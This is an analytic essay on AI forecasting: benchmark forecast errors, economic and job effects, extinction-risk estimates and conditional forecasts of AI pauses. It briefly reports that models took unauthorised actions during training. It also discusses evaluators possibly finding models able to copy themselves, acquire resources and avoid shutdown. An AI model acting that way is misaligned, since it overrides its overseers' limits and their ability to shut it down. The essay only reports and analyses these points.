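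A purely mechanical forecast supports his explanation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability and extends the trend. The same method, applied a year earlier, would have underestimated the progress that followed. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 made the error larger. The method extends the trend however implausible the result seems, so at least part of the error came from a real acceleration and not from forecasters' timidity.

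Todd also says he treated the S-shaped curve of test scores too much like a straight line. LEAP's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro looks like the same mistake. A rise from 14% to 33% in four years is a steady gain of nearly five percentage points a year, but the odds of success grow only about 1.3-fold annually. On OSWorld, the odds grew eightfold in 2025.

The forecasts for 2025 only partly fit the S-curve explanation. If people treat the curve as a straight line, their forecasts should be too low in its early and middle parts and too high near the top. Respondents' forecasts were too low on Cybench and OSWorld and too high on SWE-Bench Verified, but almost exactly right on FrontierMath, which had started lowest. Measured in odds, they were too low on OSWorld by about as much as they were too high on SWE-Bench Verified. The S-curve also can't explain the errors in the revenue forecasts, since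 revenue has no ceiling at 100%. Respondents expected revenue to grow more slowly than it did.

The choice of questions probably matters too. Benchmark makers look for tasks that current models fail but developers are trying to master, and organisers prefer tests with plenty of room for improvement. Few questions cover abilities that have stalled. Some of the experts who spoke to Alexander don't think there is an anomaly to explain. The slow forecasts come from roughly three separate periods, 2021–22, 2023 and 2025–26, and the fairly accurate survey for 2025 overlaps the last of these. If forecasts were equally likely to be too slow or too fast, all three would be too slow one time in eight. This suggests a bias towards slow forecasts, but the evidence is much weaker than the long list of missed benchmarks implies.

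Some forecast errors come from the measurements. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind such forecasts, found that revised benchmarks didn't always keep the same scale, that test procedures changed, and that many results depended on a few sources. The survey for 2025 had several of these problems. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July. The starting score of about 24% on FrontierMath came from OpenAI, but the final score came from Epoch AI, whose best figure for o3 was 18.7%. Discrepancies of this size could make a slightly wrong forecast look right, but they can't explain a score of 53% when the experts expected 14%.

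### Whether to correct for past underestimation

Past forecasts have been too slow, but officials who move the next one forward will improve it only if the forecasters haven't already made that correction, and many have. Before OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual score. After the announcement, it was about 10% above. Some forecasters who overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified had reasoned that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb, which was the lesson of earlier misses. Todd says that he had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved, so adding a further year of progress to his numbers now would make the same correction twice.

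The direction of the error can also change within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo lengthened their timelines during 2025, partly because events were moving more slowly than in their scenario. Their team then shortened the timelines in 2026. A government that changed its plans after each revision would have been late both times.

A correction based on past forecasting errors is more reliable when it is applied to the same quantity over the same length of time. Forecasters expected AI revenue to double or triple in 2025, but it grew 4.8-fold. Assuming another 4.8-fold rise would have given a forecast of about $146 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined by the end of 2026. That would have been a better guide than the superforecasters' $90 billion, which OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed by July. Raising the forecast of public concern in the same way would have made it worse, because it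 was already more than three times too high.

The case for correcting a forecast based on past misses is much weaker when the forecast is about AGI. Every miss scored so far is on a forecast that looked at most a few years ahead, and all of them come from a period when developers could increase training compute about fivefold a year, a pace that may not last beyond 2027. The record justifies giving early dates more probability than forecasters first gave them, but not ruling out late dates, as shifting the whole range earlier would do.

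### From technology to politics

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, says that by 2025 the story read like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked each claim and found a clear split. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. He was also roughly right in putting the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

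Kokotajlo's political and cultural predictions mostly failed. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into ideological blocs, and AI systems that shifted people's political views. He now says the propaganda was less extensive than he feared, and that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion. AI 2027 also wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026. In December 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing independently.

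Nardo argues that people in the field forecast capabilities well because they took exponential graphs seriously, and that no such graph exists for a president's views or relations between Washington and Beijing. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from two scenarios that share an author. Neither gave a probability for each event, and predicting that Chinese laboratories will merge is much more specific than predicting that AI assistants will spread. The prediction about China could also come true late. If events move at 70% of the scenario's pace, something due in mid-2026 would happen around January 2027.

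Superforecasters, whose record is mostly on politics, have forecast politics better than AI capabilities, while the reverse is true of AI specialists. Relying on one group for both subjects means using its weaker forecasts. A minister who wants to know whether China will merge its laboratories would do well to get a capability forecast from people with a record on AI, then give it to people with a record on Chinese politics and ask them about the merger.

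Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions is also little help to governments in deciding whom to believe about long-term danger. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their ratings of the risks to humanity by 2100. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of that at 1%, and the experts at 9%.

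## Forecasting harm and economic effects

A government could know exactly what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still badly misjudge how many jobs AI will replace or how much damage criminals will do with it. Those effects also depend on who gets access to AI, how they use it and how others respond.

### From a capability to its effects

Suppose an official wants to know the chance that criminals will use AI to shut down a hospital by 2028. For that to happen, someone has to build a model that can break into hospital computers, and criminals have to get hold of it, choose to use it against a hospital and get past the defences. Before the harm appears in statistics, investigators have to measure the damage and work out that AI played a part. Economic benefits depend on similar steps. Firms have to get access to a model, adopt it and reorganise work around it, and the gain has to be large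 enough to show up in national accounts.

The chance of the final outcome is the product of the chances at each step, if each is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. In this invented example, three forecasters agree about the capability but disagree about the later steps.

| Step | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model has the capability by 2028 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
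| Criminals get access to it | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| They use it against a hospital | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| The defences fail | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of a successful attack | 0.5% | 5.4% | 19% |

C's answer is 35 times A's. A perfect capability forecast would barely help, because raising 90% to 100% would only increase B's answer from 5.4% to 6%.

The risk of harm also depends on the number of attempts. If each of 100 independent attacks has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Two analysts can therefore disagree about the danger because one considers a single attack and the other considers all of them. Access to AI affects both the number of attackers and what each can do, so forecasts of biological risk, for example, have to state which safeguards they assume.

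*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports experts' forecasts of losses from cyber-enabled crime, collected in wave 9 of the LEAP panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. These forecasts imply growth of about 14% and 22% a year, but reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The experts may have good reasons to expect slower growth, but a ministry should ask for them, especially as many panellists wrote that AI favours attackers. The FBI's total can also mislead as a measure of harm from AI, because it rises when victims become more willing to report and includes plenty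 of fraud that doesn't involve AI.

### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. The working paper comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the team surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

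Participants made overall forecasts for the American economy, then separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% probability, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. The table gives their median forecasts. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

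| Measure | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth (five-year average) | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Unemployment at ages 20–24 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

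These are modest effects for a technology that would outperform people at most things. Labour force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and economists expected it to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even with slow AI progress, mainly because the population is ageing. With rapid progress they expected it to fall to 55%, which would mean roughly 10 million fewer people in the labour force than with slow progress. AI experts expected more growth in the rapid scenario, at 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, but no group's forecast came near the 30% that some economic models produce. Amodei has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

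Economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that adoption would be slow, as it was with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and falling immigration. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. The forecast of 10.1% for AI use in 2030 looks low, since a similar measure that Todd cites was already at 5.7% by the end of 2025.

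The medians also leave out a wide range of possible outcomes. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions, which gave about a 14% chance that participation would fall below 45% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The forecast probability of rapid progress was also 14%, so the overall chance of participation falling that low in this way is about 2%. A finance ministry that planned only for the median would have no plan for tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

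### Whether the disagreement is about AI or the economy

An earlier analysis concluded that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030 into differences between economists and each economist's own uncertainty.

| Share of the variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
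|---|---|---|
| About AI's pace | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| About growth at a given pace | 78.7% | 16.1% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects matters about 50 times as much as disagreement about the pace of AI development, and the economists' own uncertainty outweighs both. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 40% of the variance.

The economists do disagree about pace. A quarter of them gave rapid progress less than a 7% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 20%. But if two economists who gave it 7% and 20% agree that it would add one percentage point to growth, their overall growth forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. If they thought it would add ten points, the gap would be 1.3. Differences over pace have little effect on the growth forecasts in this survey because the economists think even rapid progress would add little to growth by 2030.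 Among people who expect explosive growth from advanced AI, forecasts depend heavily on when it arrives, so the earlier analysis could be right about the dispute between economists and AI companies.

The method may overstate disagreement about economic effects in two ways. Each scenario combines research, coding and robotics, so two economists who appear to disagree about economics may have imagined different things under the same label. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of the two is likelier as disagreement about effects. The second problem is small, because median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart, which by a rough calculation could explain about 2 of the 16 percentage points.

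To forecast growth over the next few years, a treasury would therefore learn more from research on how firms adopt AI than from a better estimate of when the next capability will arrive. It would still have to choose a policy, and people with similar forecasts can disagree about which to choose. The public's forecasts were close to the economists', but 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with only 14% of economists.

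### What payrolls show so far

The best current evidence on jobs in the United States comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same firms until June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%.

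Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. Firms mostly reduced hiring rather than dismissing more people, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

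Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their figures don't establish that AI is the cause. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap remains when technology firms are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which weakens two popular alternative explanations. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain. A Danish study that Karger and colleagues cite found a similar decline, but the decline was not linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

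The economists' forecasts are consistent with stable overall employment, although it is too early to score them. But they could be right about every national average while one group of workers does badly. For example, someone who fails to get a first job in customer service and takes one in a restaurant instead does not change the participation rate. The economists also ranked occupations by expected growth, and their rankings showed no relationship with exposure to AI. That may be a reasonable forecast for workers of all ages taken together, but it would not have warned an education ministry about graduates.

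### Estimates of catastrophe and extinction

Forecasters have much less evidence to use when they estimate the chance of a catastrophe. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that extinction meant a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts estimated 0.25% or less, and another quarter estimated 12% or more.

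People often confuse these figures with the estimates for extinction from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives those as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, quoted the all-cause figures as AI figures in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024, *#200*).

The two groups made similar forecasts on questions with past data, such as how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed most about AI. Most participants expected AGI by 2100, but when the organisers asked superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, their median probability of extinction rose only to 1%. The superforecasters mainly doubted that a powerful AI would lead to the death of nearly everyone.

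The groups still disagreed after four months of discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests this is because people look harder for evidence that supports their own view when nobody will ever check the answer. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated how worried others were. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show which group was wrong.

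In 2026, wave 9 of LEAP asked experts about AI-caused catastrophes on the same scale, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress to 2030. These are their median answers.

| AI-caused catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The slow scenario describes AI only up to 2030, so progress could still speed up in the 70 years to 2100. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

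Forecasters considered smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, of an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, both groups saw a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, which for the experts implies an overall chance of about 15% by that date. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

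Officials have to check what "catastrophe" means in each survey before comparing such numbers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%, which is hard to reconcile with LEAP's 15% for a looser definition. The surveys are compatible only if the risks would mostly occur together or if the MIT experts counted harms in which AI plays a smaller part.

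Whether AI causes harm depends partly on what governments do, and forecasters are unsure about that as well. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

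### The case against using these probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments using estimates of the probability of extinction by AI to justify burdensome restrictions, for example on open models. They accept that researchers may make these estimates, but argue that a government owes the people it restricts a reason those people can examine. A forecaster could justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a track record, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for extinction by AI.

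An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no such class for extinction by AI. People have proposed some, including the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution. Freitas Groff (2023) collected benchmarks from several classes, and had to handle yearly risks, such as an asteroid strike, separately from one-time events, such as the creation of a new technology. The estimate depends largely on which class is chosen, and the data don't show which choice is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise is therefore sound for extinction, but it is much weaker for smaller harms such as fraud and cyberattacks, which have happened many times.

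A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin agriculture. Forecasters have nothing comparable for estimating how likely people are to lose control of an advanced AI. Trends in compute and time horizons help forecast the first step, the arrival of the capability, but the superforecasters and experts disagree mostly about later steps.

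The argument about track records is partly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better Brier score. They conclude that a habit of exaggerating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

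The number is that large only if the two forecasters answer different questions, which leaves a lot of room for luck. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a chance below 1%, and about 80,000 questions are enough. Only about 800 of those would concern such rare events, so a researcher could ask just those 800. An even simpler test is to check 300 unrelated events that a forecaster gave a 1% chance each. If none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only 5% of the time.

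Researchers can therefore detect when forecasters habitually say 1% for events that almost never happen. But they would need tens of thousands of questions to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million, and a good record on floods and coups wouldn't show that someone is right about AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, three leading researchers in the field, had conceded much of this before the tournament began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), they call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing usable forecasts of such risks.

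Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The tournament provides some support for this. 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Their other reason, that scoring rules punish low estimates so severely that an unsure forecaster will choose the top of their range, is less convincing because, as they note themselves, the rules reward reporting the average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should say about 0.5%, which is also the right figure to use in a decision.

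Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the possibility that the estimates are too low, because they think the people who want restrictions have to prove their case. That political principle doesn't show that the estimates are too high. They also advise anyone who does use the estimates to prefer those of superforecasters, but superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress by more than experts have. A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate these risks, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" them.

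### The replies

Karger's main reply, in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, is that officials already rely on unstated forecasts. A legislature makes an assumption about whether the risk of extinction from AI is big enough to matter when it holds hearings on the subject or ignores it. Written numbers at least let people see where they differ. He compares them to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s.

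Karger is right that officials can't avoid an implicit estimate, but an explicit one may still be inaccurate. The comparison with inflation is weak because statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Karger admits that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable answers about very unlikely events, and the public's answers about extinction depended heavily on the question's format. Often, though, officials only need to know whether the risk is high enough to justify a particular measure. If the measure is cheap, they may make the same decision whether the risk is 0.4% or 3%.

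Disagreement between forecasters can also be informative. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger says they each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly changed their minds. The groups gave almost the same chance, 88% and 90%, that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. Much of their dispute was about timing, since over the next 1,000 years the worried group gave a 40% chance of a disaster at least as bad as AI halving the human population, and the sceptics gave 30%.

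They also looked for events before 2030 that would settle the argument. The best one they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap, so a government that waits for the two sides to agree will probably wait a long time. Both groups would be alarmed if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said they would then raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding. There were few participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so their estimates are weak evidence of wider opinion, but a government can use them to decide what to monitor.

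Rough estimates may also be good enough to rank risks. The tournament's experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 3% and from nuclear war at 0.55%, while the superforecasters said 0.38% and 0.074%. The experts' figures are seven to eight times as high, but both groups considered AI a little over five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Participants who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others, so a person's general pessimism partly cancels out in a ratio.

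The ranking changes with the size of the disaster. According to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). Both groups still gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. When asked to divide $50 billion as if the world were spending nothing on any of the risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in their final answer.

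## Forecasting what a policy would change

To decide how to divide money between AI and nuclear war, a government needs to know how much the money would reduce each risk, as well as how large each risk is. Sarma and colleagues think officials have made so little use of forecasts partly because they can learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a particular action would change that chance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) likewise argues that the risk from building AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejects the comparison to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

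### What a minister needs to know

Suppose a minister is considering a pause in AI development. An unconditional forecast gives the chance of a disaster, averaged over everything the government might do. A conditional forecast gives the chance of a disaster if a pause happens, for whatever reason. A causal forecast gives the chance of a disaster if the minister imposes a pause. The minister needs two causal forecasts, one with a pause and one without, because the difference between them is the predicted effect of the decision.

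Forecasting platforms mostly ask unconditional questions. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), a question on Metaculus, asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was no for all three. A regulator could use the question to judge whether companies would act on their own, but not to learn what a pause would achieve. According to Alexander, prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because they have to refund everyone's money if the condition doesn't come true, and partly because sports betting attracts more customers.

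Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask more conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic strategies. That would be an improvement, but the answers can still mislead officials.

### How a useful pause can look harmful

In this invented example, a serious AI incident has a 20% chance of happening. Governments pause AI development in 80% of cases after an incident and in 10% otherwise. After an incident, the chance of later harm is 50% without a pause and 30% with one. If there has been no incident, the chances are 5% and 3%. A pause therefore cuts the risk by two-fifths whether or not there has been an incident. The table shows how 10,000 possible futures would turn out.

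| Situation | Number of futures | Futures with later harm |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, then a pause | 1,600 | 480 |
| Incident, no pause | 400 | 200 |
| No incident, but a pause | 800 | 24 |
| No incident, no pause | 7,200 | 360 |

A pause occurs in 2,400 of these futures, and 504 of those (21%) end in harm. Of the 7,600 futures without a pause, 560 (about 7%) end in harm. A minister who compared the two conditional forecasts would conclude that a pause nearly triples the risk.

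If governments impose a pause in every future, harm follows in 30% of the 2,000 futures with an incident and 3% of the 8,000 without one, for a total of 840, or 8.4%. If governments never pause, the total is 1,400, or 14%. Imposing a pause therefore lowers the risk, although the conditional forecasts seemed to show the opposite.

The two calculations for a pause differ only in the weight they give to the incident. Two-thirds of the futures in which people observe a pause also contain an incident, compared with one-fifth of all futures:

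Observed pause: 2/3 × 30% + 1/3 × 3% = 21%

Imposed pause: 1/5 × 30% + 4/5 × 3% = 8.4%

The incident is a common cause because it makes both a pause and later harm more likely. Scoring the forecasts wouldn't reveal the minister's mistake, because both conditional forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Nobody can score the two causal forecasts against each other in the same way, because we can observe what happens with a pause or without one, but not both.

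The minister can also use the causal figures to compare other rules. If governments paused after every incident and never otherwise, the risk would be 10%. That rule would reduce the risk by 4 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for a universal pause, but it would stop AI development in only a fifth of futures.

AI companies have behaved somewhat like the governments in the example. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work in August after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic paused training in some environments after its models took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). If companies that pause turn out to have more security problems than companies that don't, that won't show that the pauses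 caused the problems.

### Allowing for common causes

One remedy is to make a separate forecast for each state of the common cause, then average the forecasts, weighting each by how likely its state is overall. For the incident, this gives the correct 8.4% and 14%. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could do the same with many more variables, such as the state of the economy or whether the country is at war. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel, but an AI system could manage them. At least one company already tries something similar, though there are no studies of how well it works.

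The method fails if forecasters leave out an important common cause. If a company told only the government about the incident in the example, outside forecasters couldn't separate the futures with an incident from the rest, and they would get 21% and 7% again. They also have to avoid holding constant anything that the pause changes. If a pause works by delaying more dangerous models, a comparison between futures with equally dangerous models will hide its benefit. And governments have hardly ever paused AI development, so most of the 1,024 forecasts would be guesses, probably with many of the same errors.

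An official can avoid part of the problem by asking for the forecast just before the decision. By then everyone knows whether there has been an incident, and if there has, forecasters would give the minister 50% and 30%. Information that only the government has, or that arrives between the forecast and the decision, can still mislead them.

### Decision markets and lotteries

A decision market, an idea most closely associated with the economist Robin Hanson, is meant to obtain these forecasts from traders. One set of contracts pays out if harm occurs after a pause, and another pays out if harm occurs without one. The government compares the two prices and chooses the option with the lower expected harm. The market then cancels all trades on the other option.

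If traders in the example expected governments to keep reacting to incidents, the contracts would trade at about 21 cents and 7 cents. A government that thought these prices showed the effects of its choice would reject the pause and accept a 14% risk instead of 8.4%. Much of the distortion would disappear if the government promised to base its decision only on the prices, since an incident could then affect the decision only through the market. But traders would have to believe the promise, and few governments would keep it in an emergency.

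Decision markets can also be manipulated. Someone with shares in an AI company could buy contracts that pay out if harm follows a pause, driving up their price until a pause looked disastrous. If the government then decided against a pause, the market would refund those trades, so the manipulator would lose no money.

Choosing at random solves both problems in principle. A government could announce that it will decide by lottery in one case out of 20, and that trades will count only in those cases. An incident can't influence a lottery, and a manipulator would risk losing money because either option might be drawn. But no government is likely to decide by lottery whether to pause AI development, even one time in 20. The outcome of a single random decision would also be very weak evidence of what the policy does. Lotteries suit small decisions that a government makes many times, such as which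 hospitals to help first with their cyber defences when it can't help them all at once.

### Testing forecasters in a game

The Forecasting Research Institute has found a way to check causal forecasts using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change only one thing, and play on from the same point as often as they like. They can then compare the range of outcomes with and without the change, and score a causal forecast directly. Alexander describes the method but gives no results.

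The game Freeciv can test whether a forecaster can tell a cause from a coincidence, but it can't show what a pause in AI development would do. Even that test is informative only if moving from ordinary to causal questions is about as hard in the game as in the real world. Alexander sees no obvious reason why it wouldn't be. One possible reason is that an AI system may know a game's fixed rules thoroughly, whereas ministers often have to guess how companies and other governments will respond.

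AI systems have matched superforecasters on the ordinary questions in ForecastBench, but there is much less evidence that they can answer conditional ones. When the institute tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand them. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse at such questions than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average intelligent person. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell conditional forecasts, but a system's record on ordinary questions may not show a ministry how well it answers conditional ones.

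### A study of AI and biological risk

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study that used conditional questions to assess both a danger and possible safeguards. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 59% had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, first overall and then under various assumptions about AI. The experts' median answers follow.

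| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the package of safeguards, AI companies would keep their leading models closed and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

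Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. Anyone who accepted both the 0.3% and the 1.5% must have given AI at most a 20% chance of matching the virologists by early 2026, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. The two medians may come from different people, so that limit is approximate.

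The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, so it does not show that AI's new skill by itself makes such an epidemic five times as likely. If AI passes the test years early, its other abilities have probably also developed faster than expected, and some of the added risk may come from them. A law that kept models from passing this test might therefore remove much less than 1.2 percentage points of risk.

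The question about safeguards is closer to a causal one, because the experts compared futures with and without the safeguards while assuming the same AI capability. They estimated that the package would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. That reduction would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, which a government can weigh against the cost of screening. Common causes could still affect the estimate, since countries might adopt strict screening because of a recent attack. The package would also protect less if a capable open model were already in circulation, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

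Researchers can test experimentally whether AI improves people's laboratory skills, which is one step between AI and an epidemic. In 2025 the organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to language models affects those skills. Because access was assigned at random, any reliable difference between the groups was an effect of the AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. They said the risk would be twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. The trial measured only AI's effect on skill, so estimates of how that skill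 changes the risk of an outbreak still depend on judgement.

### What a six-week delay would change

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published the next day, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

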